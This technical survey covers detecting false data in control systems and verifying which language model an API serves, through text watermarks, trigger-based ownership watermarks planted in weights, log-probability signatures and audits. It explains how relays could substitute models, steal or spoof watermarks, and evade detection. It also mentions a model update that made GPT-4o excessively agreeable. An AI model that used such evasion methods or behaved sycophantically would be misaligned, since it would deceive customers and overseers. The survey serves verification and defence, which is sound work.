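Here r is the reward, x′ is the next reported state, and V(x′) is the most reward the controller expects from that state onward. If the estimates were perfect and the states genuine, d would average zero for every combination of state and action. The controller ignores combinations that have rarely occurred and raises an alarm if the average for any other combination is too far from zero.

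The test's guarantee depends on two errors. Let ε be the largest error in the controller's estimates of Q. Let Φₘᵢₙ be the smallest change that the intermediary's wrong model causes in expected value, across all combinations of state and action. Rani and Franceschetti prove that without an attack, the averages eventually stay within (1 + γ)ε of zero. During an attack, they are eventually at least Φₘᵢₙ − (1 + γ)ε away. The two ranges do not overlap if

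Φₘᵢₙ > 2(1 + γ)ε

The paper calls this the information advantage condition. For example, if γ is 0.4 and ε is 0.1, Φₘᵢₙ must exceed 0.28. When the condition holds, the probability of detecting the attack without false alarms approaches 1 as the controller collects more data.

An intermediary who attacks only a fraction ν of the time shifts the averages by only ν times as much as a constant attacker would, so νΦₘᵢₙ must exceed the same limit. If ν is 0.1, the controller's error has to be ten times smaller, which takes about 100 times as much data because such errors typically shrink with the square root of the amount of data. Substituting the model only part of the time weakens the evidence in the same way.

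Rani and Franceschetti also compare learning times. They prove that, for any detection method, the defender's required learning time must grow at least in proportion to the intermediary's. Their own test matches this rate, with a required time that scales as

t · (1 + γ)²/(1 − γ)³

where t is the intermediary's learning time. The second factor is about 9 when γ is 0.4 but 3,610 when γ is 0.9. A controller that plans far ahead may therefore need a very large head start.

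Their simulation uses a walker on a line of 11 positions, who earns most at the centre and sometimes steps too far or not far enough. With γ = 0.4, a controller trained on 5,000 steps detected an intermediary trained on 1,000. They then varied both training times and ran 1,000 trials for each combination. A straight line separated the combinations with high detection rates from those with low rates, as the theory predicts.

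The test can detect false states only if they change the expected reward. In this example, positions one step to the left and right of the centre are equally valuable. An intermediary whose model confused the two would not shift the average, even if the movements it reported were plainly wrong. A defender who also learned the probabilities of the movements could notice the error.

### Plants with a secret, changing response

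An attacker who reads and alters every channel and knows the whole plant can make false readings statistically identical to real ones. The defender can still keep part of the plant's response secret. Weerakkody and Sinopoli (2017), in *Detecting Integrity Attacks on Control Systems using a Moving Target Approach*, do this by adding a system with its own sensors. The main plant affects this system in a way that changes at random, and only the defender knows the current relationship.

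Suppose the additional sensor reports gₖxₖ plus noise of variance 1, where gₖ is a secret number with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If an attacker shifts the plant's state by 2, the additional reading changes by 2gₖ. An attacker who knows only the mean of gₖ cannot fully correct for this change, and the remaining error has variance (2 × 0.5)² = 1, as large as the noise. Shifting the state by 4 would quadruple that variance. The attacker can still correct the main sensors' readings perfectly.

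The controller does not use the additional readings to choose its commands, so control performance stays the same and the commands do not reveal the secret relationship. Weerakkody and Sinopoli suggest taking these readings from an existing by-product such as waste heat, or from added electrical circuits with variable resistors and capacitors. The defender gets the current settings from a pseudo-random generator with a shared secret seed. Sending the settings over the network would require a secure channel, and a defender who had one could use it for an ordinary watermark instead.

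Griffioen and colleagues describe two other designs. In the first, the main plant itself switches between several modes, and the attacker may know all the modes but not their order. Switching can also help identify which sensors are false, but it may worsen control. In the second, the additional sensors include a nonlinear term that is close to zero in normal operation and becomes large and unpredictable when the plant leaves its usual range. During an attack, this term hides information the attacker could use to learn the secret relationship.

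Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues simulated the design with an additional system on four connected water tanks. The attacker changed the pump voltage and tried to remove the effect from the readings. An attacker who fully knew the changing relationship could change the voltage by 5 volts and substantially disturb the water levels without being detected. If the attacker knew only the distribution of that relationship, a change of 0.2 volts was easy to detect, even with the false-alarm rate set at one in ten million.

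That attacker did not try to learn from the additional sensors during the attack. The researchers expected learning to help only slightly, because the relationship changed at every step. In real equipment, the relationship may have to change more slowly, which would let an attacker learn more about it.

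## Keyed text watermarks: what a detection shows

A text watermark is a statistical bias in a language model's word choices that can be detected with a secret key. A plant operator has to add noise to the commands to create a watermark, but a language model already chooses its words partly by chance, so its provider can let the key influence those choices instead. Several large developers now mark text this way so that others can recognise it as AI-generated. A detection links the text to the key holder, who can use one key with many models, so a customer can't rely on it to check which model is answering.

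### Green lists

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a scheme on which much later work builds. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each choice it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The watermark changes the scores:

1. The software combines the previous token with the secret key and uses the result to start a random number generator.
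2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, which contains a fixed fraction γ of the tokens, and a red list with the rest.
3. The software adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token.
4. The model picks the next token using the adjusted probabilities.

Adding δ multiplies the odds of a green token by e^δ. If the green tokens have a total probability of 25%, a δ of 2 raises it to 71%. But if one red token has a probability of 99% and green tokens make up the rest, the same δ raises their total only from 1% to 7%. The mark is therefore stronger where the model has many acceptable ways to continue (high entropy).

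The detector needs the text and the key, but neither the model nor the prompt. It reconstructs the green list at each position and counts the green tokens, G, among the T tokens of the text. Unmarked text contains about γT of them by chance, so the detector calculates

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

In a 200-token text with a γ of 0.25, about 50 tokens would be green by chance, with a standard deviation of 6.1. A text with 90 green tokens has a z of about 6.5. The 2023 paper uses a z threshold of 4, which a text with 75 green tokens would exceed, and reports a false-alarm rate of 3 in 100,000 at that threshold.

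That rate is an approximation. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that the z-score produces more false alarms than expected. Even if each token is independently green with probability 0.25, the exact chance of 75 or more among 200 is about 6 in 100,000, twice the stated rate. The difference matters mainly for a service that checks millions of texts.

### Marking text without changing the probabilities

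Green lists make the model choose some words more often, which slightly reduces quality. Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, avoid this by changing only the source of randomness. Suppose a model gives "overcast" a probability of 60% and "grey" 40%. Ordinary software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "overcast" if it is below 0.6. With the watermark, the number comes from a sequence that the key determines. Each answer has the same distribution as before, but a key holder can regenerate the sequence, align the text with it and test whether the choices fit better than chance. Stanford CRFM's explainer of the same title (2023) describes a permutation test for this, in which a p-value threshold of 0.01 gives a false-alarm rate of 1%.

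The guarantee applies to one answer at a time. In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) point out that a single fixed key makes repeated answers to the same prompt more alike than they should be.

*Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) describes how SynthID-Text, developed by Google DeepMind, chooses each token by a knockout tournament. The software draws 2^m candidates from the model's probabilities and pairs them off over m rounds. Each round has its own key. A hash, a function whose output looks random, turns that key, the last few tokens and a candidate into a 0 or a 1. In each match, a candidate with a 1 beats one with a 0, and ties are broken at random.

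In a single round with the same two words, "grey" might have a 1 and "overcast" a 0. "Grey" then wins unless both draws are "overcast", so its probability rises from 40% to 64%. If the values are swapped, it falls to 16%, and if both words have the same value, it stays at 40%. Averaged over all possible keys, the probability is still exactly 40%, but the winning word has a 1 in 62% of cases, compared with 50% for unmarked text. The detector checks for this excess by averaging the values over the whole text. If the model has only one possible next word, all the candidates are the same and the key has no effect.

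Nemecek and colleagues ran the open-source version on two open models with 8 and 9 billion weights. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector recognised 39% of 200-token prose passages and 56% to 59% of 400-token ones. On computer code it did barely better than chance, and at least a quarter of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark. The watermark affected prose quality no more than changing the random seed did. On code, it lowered one model's share of correct programs by 3.1 percentage points and caused no measurable loss in the other.

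### Completeness and soundness

Cryptographers want a watermark to be hard to forge as well as reliably detectable. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, by Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, formally defines completeness and soundness, based on earlier work by Christ, Gunn and Zamir. A watermark is complete if the detector almost never misses a marked text above a certain length. It is sound if an attacker who can request any practical number of marked texts still has almost no chance of producing a new one that passes. Spoofing, or producing text that passes although the watermarked model did not write it, is a failure of soundness.

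The definition of soundness does not cover copying, since an attacker's text counts as a forgery only if it shares no long run of tokens with the genuine texts. A passage the model wrote will still pass a year later, in a different document or as the answer to a different question. With a physical watermark, the defender can detect a replayed recording because they know which secret value belongs to each moment. The text detector receives only the text, so a detection does not show when the model wrote it or for whom.

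### Marks on commercial models in 2026

Text watermarks spread quickly after August 2, 2026, when Article 50 of the EU AI Act began requiring providers to make AI-generated content detectable by machine. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, note that the duty applies only as far as is technically feasible, taking cost and the state of the art into account. About 190 organisations signed a voluntary code of practice for complying.

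Google has used SynthID-Text in its Gemini products since 2024. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the company uses a version of the same method and applies it worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the watermark to one region. OpenAI followed in October with textGrain. *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that textGrain covers eligible output from ChatGPT and Codex in the EU, and that API customers anywhere can opt in. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the detector catches about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages at a target false-alarm rate of 1%, but only 17% after someone has changed a quarter of the words.

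Few people can run these detectors. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a private preview for groups such as regulators, journalists and independent researchers, and for selected businesses legally required to check their own Claude output. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes giving researchers access first, and calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations.

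Anthropic says even a correct detection shows only that Claude was probably involved at some point, and cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of a press office that uses Claude only to tidy or translate its own release, which then carries an AI watermark.

### One watermark, several models

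Two reviews of API security reject text watermarks as a way for customers to check a model's identity. Cai and colleagues wrote in 2025 that these watermarks serve the provider and that several models behind an API might share the same one. In November 2026, Zhou and colleagues similarly concluded that the text-tracing methods they reviewed are all operated by providers and do not help customers check what a service is running.

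The first objection applies to Anthropic's products. The company lists 19 models, both large and cheaper ones, that carry its text watermark. It describes a detection as evidence that Claude was involved, without naming a particular model.

Desyatirikov found signs that some of these models share keys. He asked them to write a sentence containing a 40-digit number and finish it with one of four fruits. If the watermark depends on the preceding tokens, changing the last digit should push the choice of fruit in the same direction regardless of the rest of the sentence. In September, the share of the most common fruit differed between digits by up to 57 percentage points on Fable 5.1, which already had the watermark. The difference was 12 points on Sonnet 5 and 7 on Haiku 4.5, neither of which had it yet. By November, Anthropic listed both as watermarked. The difference on Sonnet 5 had grown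 to 47 points, and its pattern across digits closely matched Fable's (correlation 0.86). Two newer watermarked models showed similar patterns.

Shared keys would explain the match, and would prevent a detector from telling these models apart. But the evidence is not conclusive. Haiku 4.5 still showed no clear effect after Anthropic marked it, and an open model without a watermark produced a 59-point difference in the same test. Fable also refused 44% of the requests, more often for some digits than for others, so the main test was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov set in advance.

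A developer could make the mark more specific with a multi-bit watermark. Nemecek and colleagues describe how these watermarks carry a short message, such as a model version, by using the message to select the key. The published form of SynthID-Text carries no message.

### When the key holder is the suspect

Suppose a customer suspects a developer of advertising its best model and answering with a cheaper one. The developer holds the key and runs the software that picks each token from a model's probabilities. That software works equally well with another model's probabilities, so the cheaper model's text would also pass the test. A message naming the model would not help, because the developer also chooses the message. The same problem arises when a sensor that reports false readings has the key to its own filter.

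An outside host that runs published weights is in a similar position. The software that picks the tokens adds these watermarks, so a downloaded model does not include one. To add one, the host needs its own key or one from the developer, and it can use either key with any model. The developer could tie a watermark to the model only by building a secret into the weights.

It is less clear what a detection shows when a cloud company sells a developer's proprietary models. Anthropic says its marked models also carry the watermark on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. A detection there is evidence against substitution only if the cloud company cannot apply the key to another model.

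### When a relay is the suspect

The two verdicts are too broad when the suspect is a relay that lacks the key. If the developer is honest, it corresponds to the honest actuator in a plant, and the relay corresponds to the channel that may report something false. A relay that answers with another company's model cannot easily add the developer's mark, so a missing mark would be evidence of a substitution.

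The detection rates for open models suggest roughly how many answers a customer would need. At a rate of 39%, twenty 200-token answers from the genuine model would produce about eight detections, while twenty from an unmarked substitute would usually produce none. Partial substitution is much harder to notice. If the relay replaces one answer in ten, the detection rate falls only to about 35%, and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would need about 1,000 answers to detect that change four times out of five. The customer would also have to know the genuine model's detection rate for the kind of request the customer sends, since code and short factual answers carry much less of the mark.

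The main practical obstacle is getting access to a detector. Without one, a customer could try to find the watermark from the outside, but this can be unreliable. Desyatirikov applied a published test for watermarks to Fable in ten configurations and never found one, although Anthropic says the model has one. One possible reason is that SynthID-Text marks the choice after a given run of tokens only the first time that run appears. If the software also counts runs in the prompt, a test that asks the model to copy text will measure only unmarked choices. When Desyatirikov made an open model count runs in the prompt, the test's score fell from 9 to 1, the same as with no watermark.

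The relay can also affect whether genuine text carries a mark. With OpenAI's API, the relay's operator decides whether to opt in to watermarking, because the operator holds the account with the developer. On six older Claude models, the watermark may be unreliable if the relay changes the sampling settings from their defaults. Text from the genuine model can therefore lack a mark. Marked text could also have come from a cheaper model by the same developer.

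### Learning a watermark from its output

Everything said about relays so far assumes they cannot produce the mark themselves. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Jovanović and colleagues that querying a watermarked API can reveal enough to spoof or remove some watermarks. The vulnerable schemes are those that shift the model's probabilities, as green lists do. With a fixed key, the software always favours the same tokens after the same context, so each answer adds evidence about the lists.

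An attacker can forge the mark without recovering the key, because a text passes if it contains enough of the favoured tokens to exceed the threshold. A busy relay would have many examples to learn from, since all its customers' marked answers pass through it. If it learned to imitate the mark, a detection would no longer show even that the developer's software was involved. Zhou and colleagues list no representative study that tested such an attack on a commercial service, so the risk to current products is uncertain.

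Delbianco and colleagues state that no strong watermark can withstand removal by an attacker who adapts to it. This is a serious problem for someone trying to identify AI-generated text, but a relay that substitutes models has a reason to keep the mark, because its absence could reveal the substitution.

### Several keys chosen at random

One response to spoofing is to make it harder for an attacker to learn the watermark from collected answers. *Mitigating Watermark Stealing Attacks in Generative Models via Multi-Key Watermarking* (Aremu, Hussein and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the provider keep r keys and pick one at random for each request. The detector tests for all of them and accepts a text as genuine only if it finds exactly one. An attacker who does not know which key marked which answer will tend to learn a mixture of the watermarks, and text forged from it is likely to trigger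 several tests or none.

Their theorem covers an attacker who cannot sort the answers by key. It assumes that the r tests are independent and that a forgery is equally likely to trigger each of them. The probability that it triggers exactly one is then at most

(1 − 1/r)^(r−1)

This limit does not depend on how many answers the attacker has collected. It is 50% with two keys and 42% with four, but it never falls below about 37%, however many keys the provider uses. The paper also describes a bound of 1/r for r keys (25% with four), but the theorem does not prove this stronger limit.

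In at least one case, the measured results were better than the theorem guarantees, with spoofing success as low as 2% for images. Aremu and colleagues also report that the method made forgery substantially less effective for text in tests with several versions of the green-list watermark. However, each additional key creates another opportunity for a false alarm. To keep the overall rate at 1% with four keys, each test may flag only about 0.25% of unmarked texts, and this stricter threshold makes genuine marks harder to detect.

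A text that passes is therefore stronger evidence that the key holder's software produced it, but not of which model was used, since the provider can use the whole set of keys with any model it runs.

### Signatures that anyone can check

Keeping the detector private creates a conflict of interest if its owner is also the suspect. Publishing an ordinary watermark key would solve that problem but allow anyone to forge the mark. Fairoze and colleagues use a digital signature instead, which has a private key for signing and a public key that can only verify. Their method hides the signature in the text:

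1. The model writes a short opening passage in the normal way.
2. The software signs a hash of that passage with the private key and adds extra bits for correcting errors.
3. For each bit of the result, the model writes another short block of text, trying again until a hash of the block gives the right bit.
4. A reader with the public key recovers the bits from the text and checks the signature against the opening passage.

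Each attempt has about an even chance of giving the right bit, so a block takes two attempts on average. Sometimes only one continuation makes sense, as when "Rex" has to follow "Tyrannosaurus". The software can then accept a wrong bit, which the error correction repairs as long as there are not too many wrong bits.

If every block leaves the model enough choice, the scheme is provably complete and sound. An attacker who collects marked answers still cannot forge a new one without breaking the signature method. Someone without the public key has no practical way to tell marked text from ordinary output. In a test with the open model Mistral 7B, GPT-4 Turbo graded marked and unmarked texts and found no clear difference in quality.

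The main drawback is the signature's length, about 1,000 to 2,000 tokens in the experiments, which is more than many API answers contain. Detection is also guaranteed only if a long enough stretch of the text survives unedited, so a relay could destroy the signature by making small changes throughout an answer.

For long answers, this would give a relay's customers a better check than a private detector. They could run it themselves, and the relay could not learn to forge the signature. The relay could still copy a signed passage from an earlier answer, because the signature covers the opening of the text and not the customer's prompt. An API customer may not need a hidden signature, though. Watermarks are useful when people copy text away from its source, but an API response can carry an ordinary signature next to the text, just as a sensor can send an authentication code with each reading.

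Fairoze and colleagues designed the method to work with any model. A valid signature therefore proves that someone with the private key ran the signing procedure, but the text could have come from a small model or a large one. A developer could use a different private key for each model to indicate which one wrote the text, but the customer would still have to trust the developer to use the right key.

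## Secrets built into a model and checked through its API

An ownership watermark is a secret behaviour that a developer builds into a model's weights to recognise the model later through an API. Unlike the software that adds a text watermark, which works with any model, it stays with one set of weights wherever they run. This makes it the published method closest to a keyed test of a model's identity. However, researchers designed it to catch people who copy a model and hide the fact, whereas a provider that substitutes a model wants customers to believe they are getting the original.

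Developers have reason to worry that their models will be copied. Liu, Shin and Wang (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, recall that Meta released its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but it appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent within days. The French company Mistral blamed another leak on an employee of an early customer. Anyone who obtains leaked weights can sell API access to the model under a different name. The developer can query that API but cannot inspect the model behind it.

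### Planting a secret and testing for it

*iSeal*, by Xiong, Wu and colleagues, describes a scheme that a court could use. It involves a developer, a suspected thief, a judge and a registration authority.

1. **Key generation:** the authority draws a random key of 32 hexadecimal characters, out of about 3 × 10³⁸ possible keys. The key determines the weights of a small encoder, which turns ordinary text into a meaningless-looking string.
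2. **Embedding:** the developer fine-tunes the model, which means training it further, to turn these strings back into the original text. The encoder remains outside the model.
3. **Query:** the judge encodes a passage and sends the resulting string to the suspected API.
4. **Test:** the judge compares the answer with the original passage. If they are similar enough, the judge concludes that the API is running the developer's model.

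A thief who controls the API can alter its answers, so the judge doesn't require an exact match. The model writes its answers in an error-correcting code, which lets the judge recover the passage even if some words are missing or wrong. The thief may learn one string and its answer during a lawsuit and train the model to forget them. In the experiments, the model could still decode other strings after this training, and the judge uses a new passage for each case.

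Xiong and colleagues report that the test always recognised the marked models, which included 12 models with up to 13 billion weights. It never succeeded with a wrong key, even one only slightly different from the correct one. The watermark made some models less capable. The average score on a set of language tasks fell from 59% to 56% for LLaMA2-7B and from 64% to 55% for Mistral 7B.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) obtained much weaker results when they tested iSeal for comparison with their own scheme in *Echoes within the Reasoning*. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, iSeal recognised 98% of cases with DeepSeek-7B but only 9% with a version of Mistral 7B. The two teams used different test procedures, so a developer would have to measure the detection rate on its own model.

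### Secrets in facts and in reasoning

*SEAL* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that further training tends to preserve a model's general abilities but erase isolated exceptions, such as unusual answers it was trained to give. The scheme therefore hides the secret in facts the model has already learned.

To store 64 bits, the developer chooses 64 facts, such as "Paris is the capital of France", and assigns each one a secret bit, 0 or 1. A model represents each word as a long list of numbers, which engineers treat as a direction in space. For each fact, the developer creates one secret direction for 0 and another for 1. A small edit to the weights then moves the representation of "Paris" towards the direction for that fact's bit, while the model still answers "France".

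The edit also slightly changes the logits of some other tokens. Before releasing the model, the developer records the pattern that each direction produces. To test an API, the developer queries it about the secret facts and checks which recorded pattern fits each response better. Later training can shift the logits, so the developer measures this shift on a separate set of facts and corrects for it. On a fine-tuned version of LLaMA3-8B, the correction reduced the number of wrong bits out of 64 from 10 to 1.

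Dai and colleagues propose accepting a claim of ownership only if every bit matches. If an unrelated model produced each bit like an independent coin toss, the chance of 64 matches would be 2⁻⁶⁴, or about 1 in 18 quintillion. But three of the five models used to test the correction still had one wrong bit, so this rule would have rejected them. Allowing one wrong bit would raise the chance of a false match to only about 1 in 280 quadrillion. The real chance could be higher, because an unrelated model's bits may not behave like independent coin tosses.

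Lu and colleagues' scheme, BiCoT, uses the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. The developer trains the model so that the representations of important tokens, such as the digits in a mathematics problem, point in one secret direction, while those of most other tokens stay at right angles to it. This affects the probabilities of the next tokens, and the developer selects 130 tokens whose probabilities respond strongly.

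The test gives the model ordinary reasoning problems and reads the log-probabilities of selected tokens. It subtracts their median shift to correct for later changes to the model, then measures how well the remaining shifts match the secret direction. The null hypothesis is that the model has no watermark. The researchers estimate the usual spread of scores from unmarked models and set a threshold that only 0.1% of those scores should exceed. They prove that changes to a model cannot increase this false-alarm rate if the noise is Gaussian and the changes shift the test and reference scores equally. Real changes can be less regular, so the software also ignores tokens with unusual shifts.

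At that false-alarm rate, the test detected the watermark every time in four models with 7 to 14 billion weights. The watermark slightly lowered the main model's score on MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge, from 73.2% to 72.4%.

### A separate code for each licensee

A developer that licenses its weights to many companies may also want to know whose copy leaked. Liu, Shin and Wang designed their scheme, PPMoE, for mixture-of-experts models, in which a router in each layer sends each token to a few of many smaller networks, called experts. PPMoE gives each licensee's copy a codeword of 16 positions, each with four possible values, which allows about 4.3 billion codewords.

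To avoid the expense of training a separate model for every licensee, the developer trains 64 small changes to the weights, one for each value at each position, and adds the appropriate 16 to each copy. Every position has a secret trigger, such as a nonsense word. When a prompt begins with the trigger, the added weights steer the router towards a particular expert, which slightly changes the probabilities of the next tokens.

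The developer reads the codeword through an API by sending prompts with the triggers and finding the marked copy that best fits the answers. There are too many codewords to try them all, so the software starts with the best guess for each position in the codeword and changes one position at a time until the fit stops improving.

Some codeword will always fit best, even if the model has no watermark. For each position, the developer therefore compares the best marked copy with the unmarked model by averaging

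log [P(answer | unmarked model) / P(answer | marked copy)]

A negative average is evidence that the watermark is present. For example, if the marked copy gives the answers twice the probability that the unmarked model does, the average is about −0.69.

Liu and colleagues tested 16 marked copies of each of five models on three datasets, for a total of 240 trials with each kind of API access. With text answers alone, they sent eight prompts for each position, or 128 queries per copy, and recovered the complete codeword in 234 trials. With the full log-probabilities of the first token, they sent 16 prompts for each position, or 256 queries per copy, and recovered it in 239. For the text test, they assumed that the API always chose the most likely token, which a host might not allow.

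None of the five unmarked base models caused a false alarm, but five models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. The result also gives little information about how often another developer's model would pass.

### What the API must return

The four schemes need different kinds of access:

| Scheme | What the tester sends | What the API must return |
|---|---|---|
| iSeal | Strings from the keyed encoder | Text |
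| PPMoE | Prompts that begin with secret triggers | Text, or all log-probabilities for the first token |
| SEAL | Queries about secretly chosen facts | Logits for selected tokens |
| BiCoT | Ordinary reasoning problems | Log-probabilities for the top 40 tokens |

Commercial APIs that return log-probabilities usually do so for at most the top 20 tokens, and Lu and colleagues found that Alibaba's returns only the top five. BiCoT as tested would therefore not work on these services. SEAL needs values for particular tokens, which may not be among the most likely. A host can also turn off log-probabilities, though Lu and colleagues argue that this would inconvenience customers whose software uses them.

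iSeal and the text version of PPMoE avoid this problem, but their queries are conspicuous. A host that notices nonsense words or meaningless strings may suspect a test and treat those requests differently. BiCoT's ordinary problems are harder to recognise.

In every scheme, the tester needs the developer's secrets. A customer who suspects substitution would have to ask the developer, or a third party with the key, to run the test. The tester could open an ordinary account with the host so that its requests look like any other customer's.

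### Hosts that deny using a model and hosts that claim to use it

*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) distinguishes ownership watermarking from checking whether a named model is still the same. In an ownership dispute, someone has disguised a copy of a model, and the owner tests it for a secret planted during training. An outsider checking whether a provider has changed the model it openly names normally has no such secret.

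A thief who denies using a model tries to remove its watermark, which is evidence of the theft, whereas a provider that substitutes another model benefits from keeping or imitating the watermark, because it supports the claim to be using the advertised model. Robustness tests for ownership watermarks mostly examine removal, so they give much less information about whether a determined provider could make an unrelated model pass.

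The consequences of errors also change. In an ownership dispute, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means that a tester wrongly accuses the host of an unrelated model once in a thousand cases. If the host claims to use the marked model, the same 0.1% is the chance that an unrelated substitute passes, and the tester wrongly accuses an honest host when the test misses a genuine watermark. If a tester had required the complete PPMoE codeword from text answers, a genuine copy would have failed in 6 of the 240 trials, a false-alarm rate of 2.5%.

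With suitable thresholds, an ownership watermark could expose an outside host that advertises a marked model but serves an unrelated, cheaper one. The developer would have to plant the watermark before releasing the weights. PPMoE also requires the unmarked weights to stay secret, so a developer cannot use it on a model whose original weights are already public.

The watermark does not protect customers from a dishonest developer, who can plant the same secret in a cheaper model. It also works poorly against occasional substitution. If a relay sends one request in ten to a substitute at random, a single iSeal query reaches the genuine model nine times out of ten.

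### Why a durable watermark cannot show that a model is unchanged

Copies of a model are often altered, so developers want an ownership watermark to survive fine-tuning and quantization. In BiCoT's tests, 94.55% of checks at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% still detected the watermark after 8-bit quantization. SEAL's API test misread fewer than 0.3% of watermark bits on average after the same change. PPMoE's API test read every position correctly after fine-tuning, and at least 84% of positions after the marked weights were quantized to 4 bits.

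This durability helps a developer identify a stolen model, but it also lets an altered model pass an identity check. A provider could advertise a model at full precision, serve an 8-bit version to save memory, and still show the developer's watermark. The watermark is evidence that the served model descends from the marked one, but not that it is unchanged.

Ristea and Mavroudis similarly distinguish between telling two models apart and noticing changes within one named model. Their example is GPT-4o, which became excessively agreeable after an update in April 2025. OpenAI withdrew the update within four days, and the model's name never changed. A watermark designed to survive fine-tuning could easily have remained readable throughout.

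To detect such changes, a tester would need a fragile mark, which breaks when someone alters the model, but it should survive changes to the provider's hardware or serving software. Those changes may be common. For two months in 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same prompt with the same settings and collected 69,600 values of a field that OpenAI provided to identify the configuration behind each response. Even model names with a fixed release date returned between 37 and 163 different values each. The field does not show which changes affected the weights, so a customer who treated every new value as an alarm would learn little about substitution.

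### The ellipse in a model's log-probabilities

Most language models already have a more fragile signature, which nobody has to plant. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2026), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, show that it comes from the final layers. Before choosing a token, a model scales an internal vector to a fixed length, which places it on the surface of a sphere. The next layer stretches, rotates and shifts that sphere into an ellipse with many dimensions. Ignoring a tiny correction that prevents division by zero, the logits are

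ℓ = W(γ ⊙ x̂ + β)

Here x̂ is the vector scaled to length 1. Training sets the vectors γ and β and the matrix W, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. At each step, log-probabilities differ from logits only by a constant, which the tester can remove. The tester then reverses the stretching, rotation and shift and checks whether the resulting vector has length 1.

In a two-dimensional case, a model might stretch the first coordinate threefold and leave the second unchanged. It would turn (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, into (1.8, 0.8). A tester who knows the stretch can divide 1.8 by 3 and recover a vector of length 1. If the tester checks the same output against a model that stretches the first coordinate twofold, dividing 1.8 by 2 gives (0.9, 0.8), which has a length of about 1.2 and fails the check.

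Finlayson and colleagues compared outputs from several open models, including two successive training checkpoints of Olmo 2. Each model's outputs fitted its own ellipse better than any other model's by several orders of magnitude. A complete set of log-probabilities for one token is enough for the test, whereas a text watermark needs many tokens. The tester does not need the prompt or the rest of the model.

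### Why the ellipse is hard to forge

A forger without the model's weights would have to produce new log-probabilities that lie on the secret ellipse. The only known way is to collect genuine outputs and calculate the ellipse from them. This takes about d(d + 3)/2 outputs if the model's internal vector has d dimensions, or roughly 8.4 million when d is 4,096. An API that returns only a few log-probabilities at a time requires several queries for each output, so doubling d makes the data more than eight times as expensive.

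Using September 2025 prices, Finlayson and colleagues estimated the cost at about $1,000 for OpenAI's small babbage-002 model, more than $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and over $16 million for a model with 70 billion weights at GPT-4 Turbo's prices.

The calculation is even harder, because doubling d multiplies its running time by about 64. The researchers recovered the ellipse of a model with a million weights and 64 dimensions. They extrapolated from tests with up to 256 dimensions on 64 processors, and estimated that the calculation would take four years for babbage-002 and about 16,000 years for a 70-billion-weight model. They warn that these figures are only a rough guide.

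This protection is weaker than standard cryptography. The difficulty grows as a fixed power of d, while the work needed to guess a cryptographic key grows exponentially with the key's length. Nobody has proved that a forger must calculate the ellipse, so a faster method may exist. The protection also works only for models with secret weights. If the weights are public, a host knows the ellipse and could adjust a cheaper model's log-probabilities to fit it.

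### Using the ellipse as a key

Finlayson and colleagues compare the ellipse to the secret key of a message authentication code. They suggest that the law could require developers to give their ellipses to a trusted third party. If a user sued over a harmful answer and the provider denied generating it, the third party could check whether the answer's log-probabilities lay on that provider's ellipse. Their example is again about denial, but the same check could test a claim that a particular model produced an answer.

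Anyone who can check the signature can also forge it, as with a message authentication code. The test could therefore expose a relay that has no access to the weights, but a dishonest developer could make a cheaper model's log-probabilities fit the registered ellipse.

Someone could also save genuine log-probabilities and rearrange them to support an answer the model never wrote, which resembles a replay attack. Finlayson and colleagues suggest keeping a database of all the provider's outputs, although this might be too expensive. The verifier could also use software that reconstructs earlier text from log-probabilities and check whether the sequence is consistent.

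Changing the parameters that determine the ellipse removes the signature. Finlayson and colleagues count this as a disadvantage because a thief could remove the signature, but it would help a customer detect an altered model. However, the ellipse depends only on W, γ and β, so fine-tuning or quantizing only earlier layers can alter the model's answers without changing the ellipse. The expected signature therefore shows that the final layers match, but the rest of the model may have changed.

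The test also needs far more data than commercial APIs normally provide. To reverse the final layer, the tester needs about as many log-probabilities for each token as the internal vector has dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions and a limit of 20 log-probabilities per request, a single token would take more than 200 requests. The API would also have to let the tester choose which tokens to measure. Finlayson and colleagues found ways to do this on a few OpenAI models, but they describe the access as limited and dependent on workarounds.

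## Audits of live APIs that use no key

A customer who has none of the developer's secrets can still compare an API's answers with answers from the genuine model. Researchers have tested commercial services this way since 2024, and in three studies between 29% and 46% of the comparisons showed a mismatch. A mismatch does not prove substitution, because honest hosts can run the same model in different ways, and a provider that substitutes only some of the time may still pass the test.

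### Comparing two sets of answers

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025) treat an audit as a two-sample test. The auditor sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether both sets of answers could have come from the same probability distribution.

Two long answers are almost never identical, even when the same model wrote both, so counting exact matches would take far too many samples. The test instead counts the positions at which two answers have the same token, written k. From these counts it calculates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

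MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

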